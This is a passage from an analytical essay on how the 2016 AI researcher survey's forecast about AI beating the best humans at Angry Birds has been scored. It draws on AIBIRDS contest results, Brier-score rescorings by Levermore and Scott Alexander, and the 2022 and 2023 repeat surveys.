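| 2018 | IJCAI, Stockholm | Eagle's Wing | planned, scores not available |
| 2019 | IJCAI, Macao | BamBirds | planned, scores not available |
| 2020 | – | apparently no contest | – |
| 2021 | IJCAI | Agent X | scores not available |
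| 2022 | IJCAI, Vienna | result not available | scores not available |
| 2023 | IJCAI, Macao | result not available | scores not available |

The last two rows of the table are based on announcements. IJCAI's *Competitions* page listed the 2022 contest for 27 July, and IJCAI scheduled the next one for 24 and 25 August 2023. Neither announcement mentions a match against people. Both include a Novelty Track, which started in 2021. In this track, the organisers add new objects or change the properties of existing ones during the contest to see whether agents notice and adapt. AIBIRDS may have continued after 2023, where the table ends.

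The Melbourne match of August 2017 therefore seems to be the last with published scores for both sides. Later evidence that people stayed ahead consists of general statements. According to text repeated in *Angry AI Birds* in December 2022, the best agents played reasonably well, but "none of them comes close to good human players", and no agent based on deep learning had yet reached a semi-final. That text may be older than the blog post.

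Wolter and colleagues went further in 2023, writing that agents had not defeated even average human players. They were also pessimistic about agents coming close to human performance in the near future. The first claim is too broad, because the best agents of 2014 to 2016 had beaten most of the conference participants on traditional levels. But Wolter's team had strong reason to want a program to win, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a victory over the best humans.

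These judgements are all about agents that students and small research teams built in 2023 or earlier. AI has improved greatly since then, so we can't infer from those defeats whether a program built with current AI would still lose.

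## How the forecast has been scored and repeated

The 2016 forecast is hard to grade because the survey asked when the task would be feasible, but graders can only see what labs and contest teams built. A leading lab might have been able to build a winning Angry Birds program without ever doing so.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, met this problem in April 2020 with another video game milestone, which was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. DeepMind had just announced Agent57, a program that beat the human baseline at all 57 Atari games in a standard test set. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) pointed out that there are hundreds of Atari games, so Agent57 hadn't literally reached the milestone. But earlier researchers had picked 50 of the 57 games at random from a longer list, so a program that played those well could probably play the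 others too. She guessed that a well-resourced lab could close any remaining gap within a year. She concluded that the milestone was more likely than not already feasible, although the median respondent had given it only a 10% chance by 2021.

Two people who graded the milestones in 2023 marked the Atari one as not reached because they looked for public results. The verdict can depend on whether a grader considers what labs could do or what they have done. Both graders also marked Angry Birds as not reached, but the two differed greatly in how they treated the miss.

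### One miss, two verdicts

Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, went through all 32 milestones. He judged that AI had reached 10 of them by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to milestone i, and oᵢ is 1 if AI reached it and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

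In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, the blogger Scott Alexander called the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling". But he singled out Angry Birds as the one task at which AI had not yet succeeded even though they had been 90% sure it would by then.

Both graders used the answers to the fixed-probabilities question, which were two years for a 10% chance, four for 50% and six for 90%. Alexander compared the 90% date, mid-2022, with the present. Levermore did two things that made the same forecast count as much less confident.

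He gave every forecast an extra year, because a lab may need up to a year to complete a task that is already feasible. The survey was about 6.5 years old, so he looked only at what researchers had expected within 5.5 years. They had given AI a 90% chance of being able to beat the best humans at Angry Birds within six years, half a year after that cut-off.

He also rounded each milestone's probability down to the last one whose date had passed. At 5.5 years, Angry Birds was past its 50% date but not its 90% date, so he counted it as a 50% forecast. The poker milestone's 90% date fell at exactly 5.5 years, which made it the only 90% forecast in his analysis. He judged that AI had reached that milestone.

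Under Levermore's rule, the squared errors for the median answers he lists total 6.80. Dividing by the 32 milestones gives 0.2125, which matches his published score. The table changes only how Angry Birds is treated, so it is an illustration rather than a full rescoring.

| Treatment of Angry Birds | Probability | Squared error | Average over 32 milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years, rounded down (Levermore) | 50% | 0.25 | 0.213 |
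| 5.5 years, on a straight line between the 50% and 90% dates | 80% | 0.64 | 0.225 |
| No extra year (Alexander's reading) | 90% | 0.81 | 0.230 |

The middle row seems the fairest for February 2023, since respondents thought the task more likely within 5.5 years than within four. Levermore warned that rounding down generally penalised the researchers unfairly, but in this case it helped them. The extra year after the 90% date ended in mid-2023, so Levermore's method would now also count Angry Birds as a failed 90% forecast, unless a program publicly beat the best players by then.

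Even the harshest treatment of the Angry Birds forecast barely changes the overall score. Six other milestones, including writing simple Python code and transcribing speech, account for 4.86 of the 6.80. Levermore thought AI had reached all six, but their forecasts counted as 10%, so each added 0.81. By this measure, the researchers were penalized far more for underestimating AI's progress with language and code than for overestimating its progress at Angry Birds.

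Levermore also rescored the forecasts as if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long. Angry Birds would then have counted as a 10% forecast, with an error of only 0.01, but the overall score would have worsened to about 0.27, so the miss doesn't show that the researchers were too optimistic in general. It does fit Levermore's narrower observation that AI progressed more slowly than they expected in games and robotics. AI had reached three of the seven milestones that counted as 50% forecasts. The four it had not reached were Angry Birds, StarCraft, folding laundry, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

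Alexander counted one failure among the three milestones with a 90% date before 2023, which were poker, Angry Birds and sorting images of unfamiliar objects into groups. If three independent forecasts each have a 90% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The miss is therefore weak evidence that the researchers were overconfident in their 90% forecasts.

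### The repeats in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked the Angry Birds question again in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 738 researchers took part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In the 2023 survey, each task received around 250 estimates. The Angry Birds question still named the IJCAI contest that year.

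In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best humans at Angry Birds by 2024. Alexander writes that this was again the earliest date for any milestone. Angry Birds did have the earliest date in the 2016 aggregate forecasts, but not in the answers to the fixed-probabilities question, which his table uses.

By 2023, Angry Birds had dropped to third place, behind writing simple Python code and writing a good high school history essay. Alexander judged that AI could already do both, so Angry Birds was still first among the tasks that AI had not yet mastered.

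Grace and colleagues plot the date from the 2023 survey on a chart without printing the number, but they report how answers to the fixed-probabilities question changed. Leaving out the most extreme answers, the average number of years until a 50% chance was 0.22 lower than in 2022. If the median fell by the same amount, it was about 1.8 years, which would put the date in the second half of 2025.

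| Survey | Respondents in the whole survey | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 4 | 2020 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2024 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 1.8 (estimate) | 2025 (estimate) |

The 2023 survey also offers a rough check on whether the choice of conferences mattered, because its organisers added four venues, including IJCAI, to the original two. For Angry Birds, the 50% dates from researchers at the original and new venues differed by only half a year, which makes it less likely that the survey sampled the wrong conferences. But most people at the new venues had probably never followed the contest either, so we can't learn much from this about how knowledgeable respondents would have answered.

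### A distance that sounds right

Alexander suspects that many respondents had no settled view and, instead of really forecasting a date, chose a number of years to convey how hard the task sounded, such as a few years for an easy one and fifty for a very hard one. The same task would then seem equally far away whenever they were asked. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that people always expect transformative AI in about 30 years.

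Alexander's best evidence comes from a task that AI had already mastered. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and Alexander counted that milestone as reached. But in the 2022 survey, the median respondent expected it in 2027. Respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood the task because it seemed odd to list one that was already finished. But Alexander also looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey ended, and the median forecasts for those ranged from four to ten years.

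We can test his idea on Angry Birds. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moved by four years, from 2020 to 2024. It would have moved by six years, to 2026, if respondents had always put the milestone the same number of years away. It would not have moved if they had always given the same date, but 2020 had already passed by 2022. Across all 32 milestones, the median move was three years.

A move of four years doesn't prove that respondents were careless, because even a perfectly consistent forecaster has to push back a date that has passed. How far depends on what the forecaster believed:

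- Someone who thinks each year brings the same chance of success should always give the same distance. That person would have answered four years again in 2022.
- The gamma curve fitted to the 2016 medians leaves about 14% for success after more than six years, and slightly more than half of that falls in the seventh year. Someone with these beliefs, on learning that the task was still not feasible in mid-2022, would have answered about one year.

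The actual answer was two years, closer to the second of these, so Angry Birds doesn't fit Alexander's idea very well between 2016 and 2022. The comparison is rough, though, because only about 20 people answered this form of the question in 2016, and by Alexander's count 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken the earlier survey.

The change from 2022 to 2023 fits his idea better. The two surveys were about 15 months apart, so the distance should have shrunk by roughly 1.2 years if respondents had kept to the same date. It shrank by 0.22 years, with a confidence interval from −0.64 to 1.08. The data are compatible with no change in the distance and fit poorly with a fixed date. The date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones, and Angry Birds seems to have been among the 11 that moved later.

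The repeat surveys add little evidence about Angry Birds. Respondents kept saying "soon", but they also put poker five years away when AI had already mastered it, so few of them can have checked how programs were doing.

### Could a leading lab have won?

One can accept every result from the contest and still deny that the forecast failed, because the defeats of small academic teams don't show that DeepMind would have lost after a year of work on the problem. Levermore accepts the general point. He notes that a task can be feasible even if no one has done it, so his count of milestones reached is probably too low.

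A forecast about what labs could do if they tried is nearly impossible to refute when no lab tries. A grader who credits Angry Birds because a lab could probably have managed it should apply the same standard to StarCraft and laundry, and the score would mostly reflect the grader's opinion of the labs. The Angry Birds question also named a public yearly contest with the same goal. The survey presented the contest only as context, not as the way to settle the question, but no other test was as close to the task.

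A public test with Levermore's extra year seems the best way to grade the forecast, though it can wrongly count a feasible task as a failure. The likelihood of this mistake depends on the date.

The aggregate median was mid-2019. On the public test the forecast was wrong, since people were still ahead that year. A lab that started in mid-2019 would have had until mid-2020, and it might have done much better than the contest teams. Agent57 and Pluribus had both appeared by then, so leading labs were very good at games. But both programs could practise on exact copies of the games they would later play, which wasn't possible for new Angry Birds levels, so their success doesn't show that a lab would have beaten the best humans.

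On the fixed-probabilities question, the 90% date was mid-2022, and the deadline for a working program was mid-2023. ChatGPT had been released by then, but the most impressive progress was in language and code. Levermore and Alexander both thought that AI still couldn't match a human novice at a randomly chosen computer game after ten minutes of play, or beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Those milestones, like new Angry Birds levels, require a program to adapt quickly to something unfamiliar. The forecast failed the public test again. It could still have been right about feasibility, but the possibility that a lab might have succeeded is not enough to defend a 90% forecast.

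Levermore left out the fixed-years question because none of its dates had arrived. The first now has: the forecast gave a 90% probability for mid-2026, and the extra year moves the deadline to mid-2027. AI has improved so much since 2023, especially at writing software, that a leading lab could probably build a fast copy of the game, train a program on it and correct for the differences from the original. The contest results of 2017 to 2023 are poor evidence against this. If a program publicly beats the best players by the deadline, the forecast's squared error will be 0.01. If nobody builds one, its squared error on the public test will be 0.81, even though the researchers may well have been right about what was feasible.

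Even a win at AIBIRDS might not fulfil the forecast, because the question is about the best human players. The Atari milestone was easier in this respect, because a program only had to beat professional game testers. Grace noted that the testers in the original comparison had practised each game for about two hours, and that she had found higher scores online for several games. Conference participants are a similarly weak standard for Angry Birds.
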